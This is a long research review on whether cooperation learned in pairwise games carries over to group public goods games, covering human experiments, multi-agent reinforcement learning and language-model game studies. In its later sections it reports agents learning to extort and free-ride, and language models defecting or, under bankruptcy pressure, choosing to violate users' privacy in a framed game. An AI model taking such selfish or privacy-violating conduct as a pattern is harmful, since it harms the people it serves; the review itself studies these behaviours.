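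With these shares, group size could also affect how often a person cooperates, even if their disposition stays the same. If a third of people are free-riders, the chance that a player has at least one free-rider among their co-players is 33% in a pair, 70% in a group of four and 97% in a group of ten. Someone who cooperates only if everyone else does would often cooperate in pairs but almost never in a group of ten. Someone who matches the average contribution would be much less affected, because the expected average is the same in all three cases. Experimenters therefore need to know which kind of conditional cooperator they have before they interpret a drop in cooperation from pairs to groups.

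Hiraishi and colleagues studied twins to estimate how much genes explain these differences between people. Identical twins share all their genes and other twins share about half on average, so identical twins should be more alike in traits that genes influence. The correlation between identical twins was 0.05 for contributions made without knowing what the others gave, and 0.21 for contributions made when the others gave 16 tokens or more. Genes explained an estimated 6% of the variation in the first kind of decision and 13% in the second, but these estimates are quite uncertain because only 127 complete pairs took part.

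These estimates are lower than most of those the paper cites for two-player games, which include 42% for responses in an ultimatum game and 31% for a modified dictator game. The samples and methods differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the games themselves. Low heritability doesn't rule out a stable disposition, because twins could acquire one from experiences they don't share. Most of the variation in the twin study falls under experience, but that category also includes measurement error.

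### From pairs to a group

*Habits of Virtue* tests whether experience in one game changes behaviour in another. In the main experiment, participants at Harvard played about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. Mutual cooperation paid 4 each and mutual defection 1 each in both treatments, but other conditions differed:

- In the cooperative treatment, a player who defected against a cooperator got 5, and another round followed with a probability of 7/8. Defecting gained 1 immediately and put 3 at risk in each of seven further rounds on average.
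- In the other treatment, the defector got 6, and another round followed with a probability of only 1/8. Defecting gained 2, while the expected future loss was about 0.4.

As Peysakhovich and Rand intended, people cooperated in about 71% of rounds in the cooperative treatment and 15% in the other. Everyone then played the same one-shot, anonymous games, where cooperating could bring no future reward. They received no feedback between games. The public goods game had four players and a multiplier of 1.6. The table gives the average share of the available money that participants passed to others.

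| Decision | After defection paid | After cooperation paid | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the public goods game | 26% | 40% | 13 |
| Gift in the dictator game | 10% | 23% | 13 |
| Repayment in the trust game | 22% | 34% | 12 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 35% | 38% | 3 |
| Sending money in the trust game | 46% | 55% | 8 (not significant) |

People who had cooperated in pairs gave 50% more to a group. This is direct evidence that the effects of pairwise experience can carry over to a group game, although the games differ in the number of players, the available actions and the chance of reciprocity.

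However, the treatment explained only about 4% of the variation in contributions, so differences between individuals mattered far more. The experimenters also assigned treatments to whole sessions rather than to individuals, and they ran only six sessions. Six sessions can be split into two sets of three in 20 ways, so the smallest p-value that a two-sided exact permutation test on whole sessions could give is 2/20, or 0.10. That is above the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the difference between treatments.

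A second experiment, with 237 people recruited online, better isolates the effect of partners. Each participant played against strategies that other people had chosen in advance. Some met four partners who played tit-for-tat, and others met four who always defected. The chance of another round was 0.8 for everyone, unlike in the laboratory, where the difference in partners came with shorter games. Participants then divided 80 cents with a stranger who had not played the earlier games. Those who had met tit-for-tat gave 27%, and those who had met defectors gave 17%. This experiment had no public goods game, so it supports a general spillover but does not show that cooperation carries over from pairs to groups.

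Neither experiment had a group that went straight to the one-shot games, so the 13-point difference could mean that cooperation made people more generous, that defection made them less so, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand predict that people in countries with strong institutions already behave like those in the cooperative treatment. Hiraishi and colleagues' participants, who hadn't played anything first, gave 7.25 tokens. That is 36% of their endowment, much closer to the cooperative treatment's 40% than to the other treatment's 26%. This fits the prediction, although the two samples come from different countries. If the prediction is right, the experiment mostly shows that people can learn to be less cooperative.

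People's preferences may have changed, or only their expectations. Expectations alone could explain the difference in the public goods game. If participants responded to the others as the Japanese twins did, a 13-point difference in contributions would require a difference of about 34 points in what they expected the others to give. That seems possible, since people had cooperated in 71% of rounds in one treatment and 15% in the other. Expectations can't explain the difference in the dictator game as easily, because the recipient makes no decision. The difference remained in the online experiment, where the recipient hadn't taken part in the earlier games.

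Peysakhovich and Rand attribute the results to habit. According to their social heuristics hypothesis, people adopt whatever behavior usually benefits them as their default, then apply it in unusual situations unless they stop to think. After the games, participants answered three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The earlier treatment made a difference of 16 points among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, and no significant difference among the 31 who got all three right.

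Other evidence for this mechanism is mixed. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022) reviews experiments that put people under time pressure to make them rely on intuition. Some found more cooperation, some less, and some no effect. In one meta-analysis, the average effect came from experiments that told people to follow their emotions, but in a reply to it, the effect persisted in one-shot games without such instructions. The dispute leaves the explanation for the spillover uncertain but doesn't affect the evidence that the spillover occurs.

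### How long does it last, and does it work in reverse?

Spillovers may fade quickly once they cost money. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two studies, by Duffy and Ochs and by Fréchette and Yuksel, in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that favoured cooperation and then versions that did not. Cooperation fell sharply at the change, then declined further to a very low level. The higher cooperation in the first decision after the change suggests some carry-over. The one-shot games in *Habits of Virtue* could not reveal such a decline because participants got no feedback between them.

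Repeated pairwise play doesn't always carry over, either. In another experiment that Peysakhovich and Rand cite, Bohnet and Huck found that people behaved the same way in a one-shot trust game whether they had previously played with a fixed partner or with strangers.

There is less evidence on whether experience in group games carries over. Cooper and Stockman studied a public goods game in which the group had to reach a threshold. Earlier experience under rules that emphasised different kinds of fairness had a relatively small effect that quickly disappeared. The Buryat participants went from a group game to pairs, but they all played the same group game, so their results can't isolate its effect. A proper test of carryover from groups to pairs would randomly assign people to public goods games that do or do not support cooperation, then have everyone play the same prisoner's dilemma.

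Willingness to punish didn't carry over the way generosity did. In another experiment, with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand let participants pay to reduce someone else's earnings. People from the cooperative treatment punished selfishness more than people from the other treatment when they were outsiders to the game, but they didn't punish low contributors more when they were members of the group in a public goods game. Generosity and punishment within a group may therefore depend on different things, even though cooperation in large groups can depend on both.

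### Are contributions just confusion?

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argue that contributions to public goods games partly reflect confusion about the payoffs. A person who hasn't noticed that keeping tokens always earns more may contribute in the hope of a profit, and may copy the others on the assumption that they know what they are doing. In experiments by Burton-Chellew, West and a colleague, people still divided into free-riders and conditional cooperators when they knew that their co-players were computers, which they can't have been trying to help.

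If this is right, people's behavior in two games may be correlated because some of them misunderstand both, and behavior may spill over from one game to the next because people didn't notice the game had changed.

Experimenters usually reply that they check for understanding. Hiraishi and colleagues made participants answer four control questions correctly, and excluded 21 who needed a lot of help. The rest still gave over a third of their tokens. But such checks are a weak defence, because someone can calculate a payoff correctly without seeing that giving nothing always earns them the most.

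The dictator game provides better evidence against confusion as the explanation, because it is hard to misunderstand a game in which one simply keeps money or gives it away. Dictator gifts were correlated with public goods contributions, and the earlier treatment changed both by a similar amount. In the online experiment, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the analysis without the quarter of participants who had failed a question about the dictator game. The difference between treatments fell from 8.6 cents to 7.3 cents but remained significant.

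The results for the three puzzles are harder to interpret. People who got a puzzle wrong might have been following a habit, as Peysakhovich and Rand believe, or they might have been more likely to misunderstand the public goods game. To separate habit from weak arithmetic, they repeated the analysis counting only the tempting wrong answers and found a similar pattern. That doesn't rule out confusion, because a person who jumps to the tempting answer in a puzzle may do the same with a payoff rule. But they estimate from a statistical model that people who solved all three puzzles contributed about a third of their endowment to the public good after either treatment. These people would have given much less if contributions were only a mistake.

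Confusion probably explains some of the giving in public goods games, and perhaps some of the change in behavior when people move from pairs to a group. It explains the spillover to the dictator game poorly.

### What this implies for trained agents

The human evidence is a reason to doubt that pairwise games can teach only a rule for dealing with one partner. It doesn't contradict the *Pedagogical Games* result, though, because most of the human outcomes are small decisions about money, while *Pedagogical Games* measured harmful actions in unrelated tasks.

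The closest human equivalent to testing an agent on an unrelated task is a survey question. Peysakhovich and Rand asked participants how much they agreed that most people can be trusted, and those from the defecting treatment agreed significantly less, both in the laboratory and online. Playing pairwise games can therefore affect how people answer a question outside the games, but this result doesn't show that it changes how they treat others in everyday life.

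People also have a lifetime of experience with cooperation, and a brief experiment may only change which of their existing habits they apply. A small program that starts by acting at random has no such habits. A language model is more comparable to people because it is trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness and betrayal, but whether it responds to the same games in the same way would need to be tested separately. The speed at which spillovers fade in people is also a poor guide to how fast they would fade in a trained model. People in those experiments kept learning from their earnings, whereas a model whose training has ended doesn't adjust its parameters when cooperation stops benefiting it.

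The source of the reward matters too. Participants in *Habits of Virtue* earned their own payoffs and learned to cooperate because their partners' future behaviour made it worthwhile. The nearest equivalent among AI agents is one trained on its own payoff with a reciprocating partner. An agent trained on a moral reward may learn something different, since the reward itself can favour cooperating.

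## What do agents trained from scratch learn in each game?

A small neural network trained from a random start learns all of its behavior in the game. Networks trained only on their own payoff usually learn not to cooperate, both in pairs and in groups. In pairs, researchers have mostly avoided this by giving the agent a partner that makes cooperation rewarding. In groups, they have mostly changed the reward so that an agent also gains or loses from what happens to the others.

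### Why selfish learners defect

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of agents on an iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. At first, both agents choose at random, regardless of the previous round. Against such a partner, cooperating earns −2 a round on average and defecting earns −1, and the choice doesn't affect what the partner does next. Each agent therefore learns to defect more often. Both end up earning about −2 a round, whereas steady cooperation would have earned them −1 each.

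Once both agents defect, neither can restore cooperation alone, because a single cooperative move lowers its payoff by 1 and gets no response from its partner. An agent could learn to cooperate with a partner who already played tit-for-tat, but two agents that start by playing randomly rarely learn tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues attribute this failure to the learning method, which treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment even though the partner is learning too.

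### Shaping the partner's learning

Their remedy, known as LOLA, was one of the first methods for what researchers now call opponent shaping. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policies and V₁ for the first agent's expected total payoff. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes it to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the next learning step the partner will take to improve its own payoff. That step depends on θ₁. A partner facing tit-for-tat learns to cooperate more, and a partner facing constant defection learns to defect more. An agent that takes this into account can earn more by reciprocating, even though it cares only about its own payoff.

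In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat and cooperated. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a round-robin against other learning algorithms. The tit-for-tat result came from very simple policies, though, which were tables with one probability of cooperating for each situation (*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2022).

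LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to steer the other without accounting for the other's attempts to steer it. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several methods that try to fix this and other faults. Researchers have since applied opponent shaping to language models.

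### Learning from varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got selfish agents to cooperate without building in assumptions about how their partners learn. The agents, small networks with a memory of the game so far, played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both agents got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

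Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed programs. Each program had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation that followed as a chain of steps, and they trained separate agents to check each step.

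The agents first trained only against the fixed programs. Because every program was different, no single policy did well against all of them. The agents learned to work out how their current partner behaved and switch to the most profitable reply within the same game, without further changes to the network.

This adaptability makes an agent open to extortion. Suppose a player cooperates 70% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. The partner gives up 1 each time it cooperates and gets back 1.4 on average in the next round, so it does best to cooperate every time. The partner then earns 0.4 a round and the extorter earns 1.3. Weis and colleagues froze an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort. It earned about 0.9 a round under one learning algorithm and about 1.25 under another. In the first case, it took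 a larger share than its partner but still earned less than the 1 a round that each player gets from mutual cooperation, because the total was smaller.

Two extorters then trained against each other. In the example above, anyone who faces an extorter gains by cooperating more, and here both agents faced one. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then across training.

When agents trained on the full mixture from the start, they also reached mutual cooperation, under both learning algorithms and on average over ten runs. Two variations ended in mutual defection:

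- Agents that were told at the start who their partner was had no need to work it out during the game.
- Agents that trained only with another learner never met the variety that makes adapting worthwhile.

The result is less reliable with A2C, the more standard of the two algorithms. When two A2C extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later collapsed into defection.

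These agents have learned which actions earn the most with a given partner, which is very different from learning a cooperative disposition. Partway through training, they mostly defected against fixed programs that didn't behave like tit-for-tat. The most profitable reply to a partner who always cooperates is to defect every time, which earns 2 instead of 1. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they already adapt to their context and have trained on varied behaviour, but their evidence comes from small networks playing one two-player game.

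### A teacher for selfish learners

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that can get a selfish learner to cooperate. The agent estimates its future payoff from each combination of its own action and its partner's, and predicts how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. To estimate the partner's payoff, it swaps the two players' actions in its own payoff estimate. It then adds the result to its own expected payoff.

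The prisoner's dilemma in this study has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the agent weighs its own payoff and its partner's equally and looks one round ahead. If it expects the partner to cooperate, cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects the partner to defect, cooperating scores 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting scores 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases. The method doesn't need access to the partner's actual rewards, but its effect is close to that of a moral reward for total payoff.

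An agent like this is easy to exploit. Against a learner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it averaged 0.7 per round while the learner averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second, hostile policy that subtracts the partner's estimated payoff instead of adding it. The combined agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of a cooperator's. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then goes back to cooperating.

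Two PPO learners earned a combined 2 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. When one of them trained with a frozen copy of the switching agent as its teacher, the pair earned 5.99 out of 6. An agent that learned both policies while playing did equally well. In the traveler's dilemma, where each player names a number and the lower one earns a bonus, the frozen teacher raised the combined payoff from 14 to 19.3 out of 20, while the agent that learned as it played reached 16.8.

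The PPO learner was trained to maximise its own payoff, and with this teacher it did so by cooperating. The reported results cover only its play with the teacher, so they don't show how it would act with other partners.

In all three prisoner's dilemmas described so far, a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever the partner does. By the arithmetic in the first section, each is therefore a rescaled two-player public goods game, with a marginal return of 0.67 or 0.75. The payoffs thus don't distinguish this work from the group games. Morri and colleagues restricted themselves to two players because, in a pair, it is clear whom to punish.

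Switching also helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player game in which agents must clean a river before apples will grow. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14. A PPO learner earned 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the one that always cooperates, though these are averages of five runs with wide margins of error. The switching agent often punished its partner by zapping it, which also stops the partner from cleaning.

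### Cleanup and Harvest

CleanUp-Lite is a cut-down version of a game from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They trained groups of five agents in two video-game-like worlds that have since become standard tests:

- In Cleanup, a public goods game, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough, and waste keeps building up. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples.
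- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never if an agent strips the whole patch. Here cooperation means leaving apples uneaten.

Agents in both games can also pay to fine one another.

To check that these games are social dilemmas, the researchers trained some agents under rules that forced them to cooperate or to free-ride. They then plotted what one more agent would earn by cooperating and by free-riding, given the number of other cooperators. The payoff table in the first section gives the same comparison for the four-player game.

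Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Harvest they tended to do well early on, then got worse as they learned to strip the trees faster. Hughes and colleagues name two obstacles: several agents have to change their behaviour together, and each has to connect an action now with a loss much later. A prisoner's dilemma in matrix form has only the first obstacle, because the payoff arrives at once.

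Their solution was to make agents averse to inequality. In a group of N, agent i's reward becomes

r_i − α/(N − 1) × (total amount by which others are ahead of i) − β/(N − 1) × (total amount by which i is ahead of others)

so α acts like envy and β like guilt. In the four-player token game, a lone free-rider ends with 44 tokens while the others have 24 each. Guilt reduces the value of this outcome to 44 − 20β. Contributing gives everyone 32 and causes no guilt, so a β above 0.6 is enough to make contributing the better choice. In Cleanup and Harvest, where rewards arrive at different moments, the agents compare running totals instead.

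Guilt improved cooperation in Cleanup if enough agents had it, while envy did not. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, even when only one agent in five was envious, because envious agents fined those who took too much. A reward that produces cooperation in one group game can therefore fail in another.

### Reciprocity among five agents

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tried to adapt tit-for-tat to these worlds, where no single move counts as cooperating or defecting. They trained one selfish agent, the innovator, alongside up to four imitators. An imitator estimates how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's own future payoff, then adds these estimates into a niceness score, weighting recent actions most. It loses reward in proportion to the square of the gap between its own niceness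 and the innovator's, so its reciprocity is graded.

In Cleanup, groups with imitators cleaned and earned far more than groups of selfish agents. The innovator periodically went to the river, and several imitators followed. In Harvest, the agents began to exhaust the apples, as selfish agents do, but later recovered.

This arrangement gives the innovator far more influence than it would have in an ordinary group, because all four imitators copy it. When it acts selfishly, all four respond selfishly. Eccles and colleagues compare this to leadership and leave groups in which everyone responds to everyone for future work.

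Graded responses also had a drawback. In Coins, a two-player game in which picking up a coin of the partner's colour earns 1 point and loses the partner 2, the imitators improved cooperation but didn't perfect it. An earlier method that switches between a fully cooperative policy and a selfish one had solved the game. Eccles and colleagues think partners learn more easily from that method's sharper responses.

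In another test, several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean in Cleanup continued learning together without imitators. Contributions soon collapsed. The innovator had learned to clean because doing so was rewarding when imitators reciprocated, and its copies unlearned this without them. People's cooperation similarly fell in the repeated games that Peysakhovich and Rand cite once cooperating stopped benefiting them.

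### Rewards that include the other agents

An alternative is to reward every agent for the group's total. The first section argued that this removes the dilemma, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents learn to work together. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, found that pairs of agents in Cleanup always settled into one cleaning and the other eating, whether they shared a total reward or were purely selfish.

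They replaced the total with a score that falls when payoffs are uneven:

(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here "own" and "other" are the two agents' future payoffs, a is the weight an agent puts on its own payoff, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. The Cleanup experiments used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values and 20 apples to divide, an agent scores 10 for an even split, 3.4 if the other agent takes everything, and 0.05 if it takes everything itself.

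In a harder version of Cleanup, where cleaning failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten. These pairs collected about 70% more than pairs rewarded for the total, while cleaning almost the same amount. In the normal version, both agents cleaned in only six runs out of ten. Although Cleanup is a public goods game, nearly all these experiments used two agents. When Wei, Ogura and colleagues varied the preference for equality in five-agent Harvest, only an extreme setting helped, and it didn't fully solve the problem. They also report that their agents tended not to punish free-riders.

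All these rewards require each agent to have access to what the others earn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes that requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies the same predictor to the behavior it observes in others to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

The simplest test is Escape Room. With five agents, three must pull a lever at the same moment, and each loses 1 for doing so. Any agent at the door then earns 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. The best agents using predicted rewards reached 17, the same as agents that saw the true rewards.

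In five-agent Cleanup, the group that collected the most apples was made up of agents that saw the true rewards and were rewarded whenever the others were. They collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that used predicted rewards and were penalized for inequality collected about 12% fewer, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples. A group can therefore have a high total even when some members live off the others' work.

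The method also failed in several ways:

- In Harvest, agents with the true rewards collected more, although most of the extra apples went to one agent.
- The inequality-averse agents relied on a forecast of what each agent would earn later, so that an agent busy cleaning didn't look poor. When agents could see only part of the map, this forecast became misleading and cooperation collapsed.
- In another version, an agent's concern for the others is an average over all of them. As the group grows, the effect of its actions on any one agent counts for less.
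- In Escape Room, the same agents paid for the lever in every episode. A record of past earnings spread the cost, but the group earned less.

### What did they test outside training?

Most of these studies test whether agents learn to cooperate at all, using the game the agents trained on. For example, Mohamed and colleagues evaluate on "held-out seeds", which means they train new agents in the same game from different random starting points. The table lists the tests that go further.

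| Work | Players | New partners | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | 2 | Other learning algorithms, with both sides still learning | None |
| Weis and colleagues | 2 | Chosen fixed strategies, of the kind used in training | None |
| Morri and colleagues | 2 | A PPO learner, for the frozen teacher | None |
| Eccles and colleagues | 2 or 5 | Copies of the innovator, still learning | None |
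| Wei, Ogura and colleagues | 2 or 5 | None | None |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 2 to 12 | None | None |

Agents trained in pairwise dilemmas have done better with new partners than agents trained in public goods games, as expected from methods designed around responding to a partner. Neither line of research shows that cooperation learned in one game carries over to another.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested agents with new partners in new environments. They used Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for the dishes they deliver. Researchers usually prepare an agent for new partners by training it with many different partners in one kitchen. Jha and colleagues instead trained each agent only with a copy of itself, but in an enormous variety of computer-generated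 kitchens. They gave every method the same three billion steps of training.

Jha and colleagues then paired agents from separate training runs in 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen. Agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero in all of them, even if they had trained with many partners. Agents trained across many kitchens could still cook. They also did better with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, even though only the single-kitchen agents had trained there. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in a single kitchen learns a sequence of moves, such as walking to a particular square, while an agent trained in varied kitchens has to learn the task.

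Eighty people also played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. When paired with people, agents trained across varied kitchens scored higher than agents trained with many partners. The best single-kitchen method scored higher still, but people preferred the agents trained across varied kitchens, which adapted more and bumped into them less. Further training in one kitchen improved these agents' performance there but worsened it in new kitchens.

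This suggests that the variety of games an agent trains on may matter as much as whether they are pairwise or group games. An agent trained on one public goods game, with a fixed group size and multiplier, might learn a strategy as specific to those settings as a route is to one kitchen.

Overcooked is not a social dilemma, though, because both players always receive the same reward and an agent never has to give anything up for its partner. The agents carried over skill at working together, which a selfish agent could use just as well. Jha and colleagues note that it is unclear whether similar training could produce a machine able to harm people it has never met.

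## Does more reasoning make language models cooperate less in either game?

Language models that reason before they answer cooperate less than other models in many tests of both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. But the effect varies widely. Some models hardly change when they reason, and several newer ones defect in one-shot games whether they reason or not. Reasoning models can cooperate well when a game is repeated and cooperation earns a higher payoff. Apart from one fine-tuning experiment described at the end, these models had no training designed for the games, so the results show the starting point for such training.

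### One decision with no history

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four pairs of models, each pair from one company, and ran both games 100 times with every model. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. In their public goods game, each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool, which the game doubles and splits equally. The prompt set no goal. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

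| Models without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash and its Thinking version (Google) | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (DeepSeek) | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, extended thinking off and on (Anthropic) | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

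Reasoning made about as much difference to cooperation in pairs as in groups, except for DeepSeek-V3, which cooperated so rarely in pairs without reasoning that its rate could hardly fall. The effect varied much more between companies than between the two games. Google's reasoning model almost never cooperated, while Claude cooperated nearly as often with extended thinking as without it.

Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning, because each company trained the two models differently. The Claude comparison is cleaner, since extended thinking is a setting of the same model, and it shows only a small effect. But Li and Shirado also varied reasoning within GPT-4o by changing the prompt. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it wrote out fifteen steps, with most of the drop occurring by five or six steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond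 again lowered cooperation by about 58%. GPT-4o drew up the steps itself, and in one example it included a step to "ensure self-interest", although the prompt hadn't asked for this. Reasoning may therefore lower cooperation partly by leading a model to adopt a selfish goal when the prompt doesn't specify one.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity by telling every model to maximise its own points. They tested newer models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other social dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-30B almost always defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether reasoning was switched on or off. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

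The older GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in the other games but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. It had contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's version, which had the same marginal return of 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximise points and to reason step by step, and either instruction could explain the drop.

A model that defects after being told to maximise its own points is doing what the user asked, so the result doesn't show how these newer models would play if the prompt didn't specify a goal. They all date from 2025, and the findings may not hold for later models.

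### Does the type of game matter?

DeepSeek-V3 is the only model in Li and Shirado's table that cooperated at clearly different rates in the two games, and the payoffs could explain the difference. A player who gives 100 points in the prisoner's dilemma loses 100, and the partner gains 200. A player who gives 100 points in the public goods game loses only 50, and the others gain 150 in total.

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, found a larger difference between the games. They ran repeated versions of both with nine models, always with two players, against an opponent that always cooperated or always defected. Some prompts were neutral. Others told one of three stories in which cooperating was the ethical choice:

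- Two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them.
- Two AI companies can protect their users' privacy or violate it.
- Two makers of a cleaning product that they advertise as environmentally safe can make it so or cut costs.

In half of the conditions, the model's company would also go bankrupt if its payoff in any month fell below a threshold. The table averages the results over opponents and over conditions with and without this risk. For the public goods game, it gives the average share of the endowment contributed.

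| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, neutral | Public goods, neutral | Prisoner's dilemma, moral story | Public goods, moral story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 32% | 57% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 32% | 50% | 86% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 21% | 47% | 38% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 24% | 24% | 73% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2% | 34% | 5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9% | 3% | 13% | 33% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 33% | 7% | 16% | 77% |
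| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-235B (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| Average | 14% | 20% | 23% | 60% |

Backmann and colleagues conclude that all the models cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. Every model's overall average fits this conclusion, but the difference comes mainly from the prompts with a moral story. On those prompts the average gap is 37 points, and every model cooperated more in the public goods game. The average gap is only 6 points with neutral prompts, and o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma.

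Backmann and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the public goods game allows partial contributions, so a model can act somewhat morally. When they counted only full contributions, GPT-4o's score fell markedly, but the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed. Second, the prisoner's dilemma prompt has to list the unethical action as an option, which may make that action seem acceptable.

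Another possible reason is that nothing multiplies the pool in the morally framed public goods games. A business partner who reports one more unit of earnings loses half of it to the other partner, so their total stays the same and the game isn't a social dilemma. A model that contributes is keeping a promise or following a rule, and may not be trying to increase collective welfare. The comparison also includes no groups larger than two. It is therefore weak evidence that language models cooperate more readily in groups than in pairs.

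The risk of bankruptcy lowered cooperation in all nine models. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, for example, respected users' privacy in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative opponent, but in only 2% of rounds once its company could go bankrupt. Such large shifts within one game make it hard to assign a model a fixed level of cooperation.

The study also only partly supports the idea that reasoning reduces cooperation. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-235B cooperated least, but o3-mini cooperated more than two of the six other models did when the prompt included a moral story. All the prompts asked for step-by-step thinking, so even the models not specially trained to reason did some reasoning.

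### Repeated play in groups

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of their public goods game, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. The players learned the results after each round, but the prompt didn't tell them in advance that they would play again. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o contributed almost all the time and earned an average of 3,932 points. Groups of o1 contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740. (These figures appear to be the group's total gain from contributing, which can't exceed 4,000 over ten rounds.)

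In groups of two GPT-4o players and two o1 players, GPT-4o at first contributed 95% of the time and o1 contributed 20% of the time. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 contributed more, until the group contributed less than half the time. GPT-4o's decline resembles that of human conditional cooperators. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

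Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models a way to single out free-riders. Seven players, all using the same model, played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, players first chose between an institution where they could only contribute and one where they also received 20 extra tokens to keep or spend on rewarding or punishing fellow members. Each token spent on a reward gave its target one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Players could see what others had done in earlier rounds, but the experimenters changed the players' labels each time, so nobody could track a particular free-rider across rounds.

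The four models without special training in reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and never gave 5 or fewer. The reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6, and o1-mini gave 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions. People in the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted gave 18.3 on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the reverse.

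Contrary to the headline result, o3-mini's average contribution rose across three levels of reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. The highest level was tested in a single run in which contributions swung up and down, so this isn't strong evidence that reasoning increases cooperation. Still, it shows that even if reasoning models cooperate less than other models, more reasoning by the same model need not reduce cooperation.

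At the highest reasoning level, o3-mini also earned 37 tokens per round. Each player would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, so punishment must have destroyed more tokens than the group gained from its contributions.

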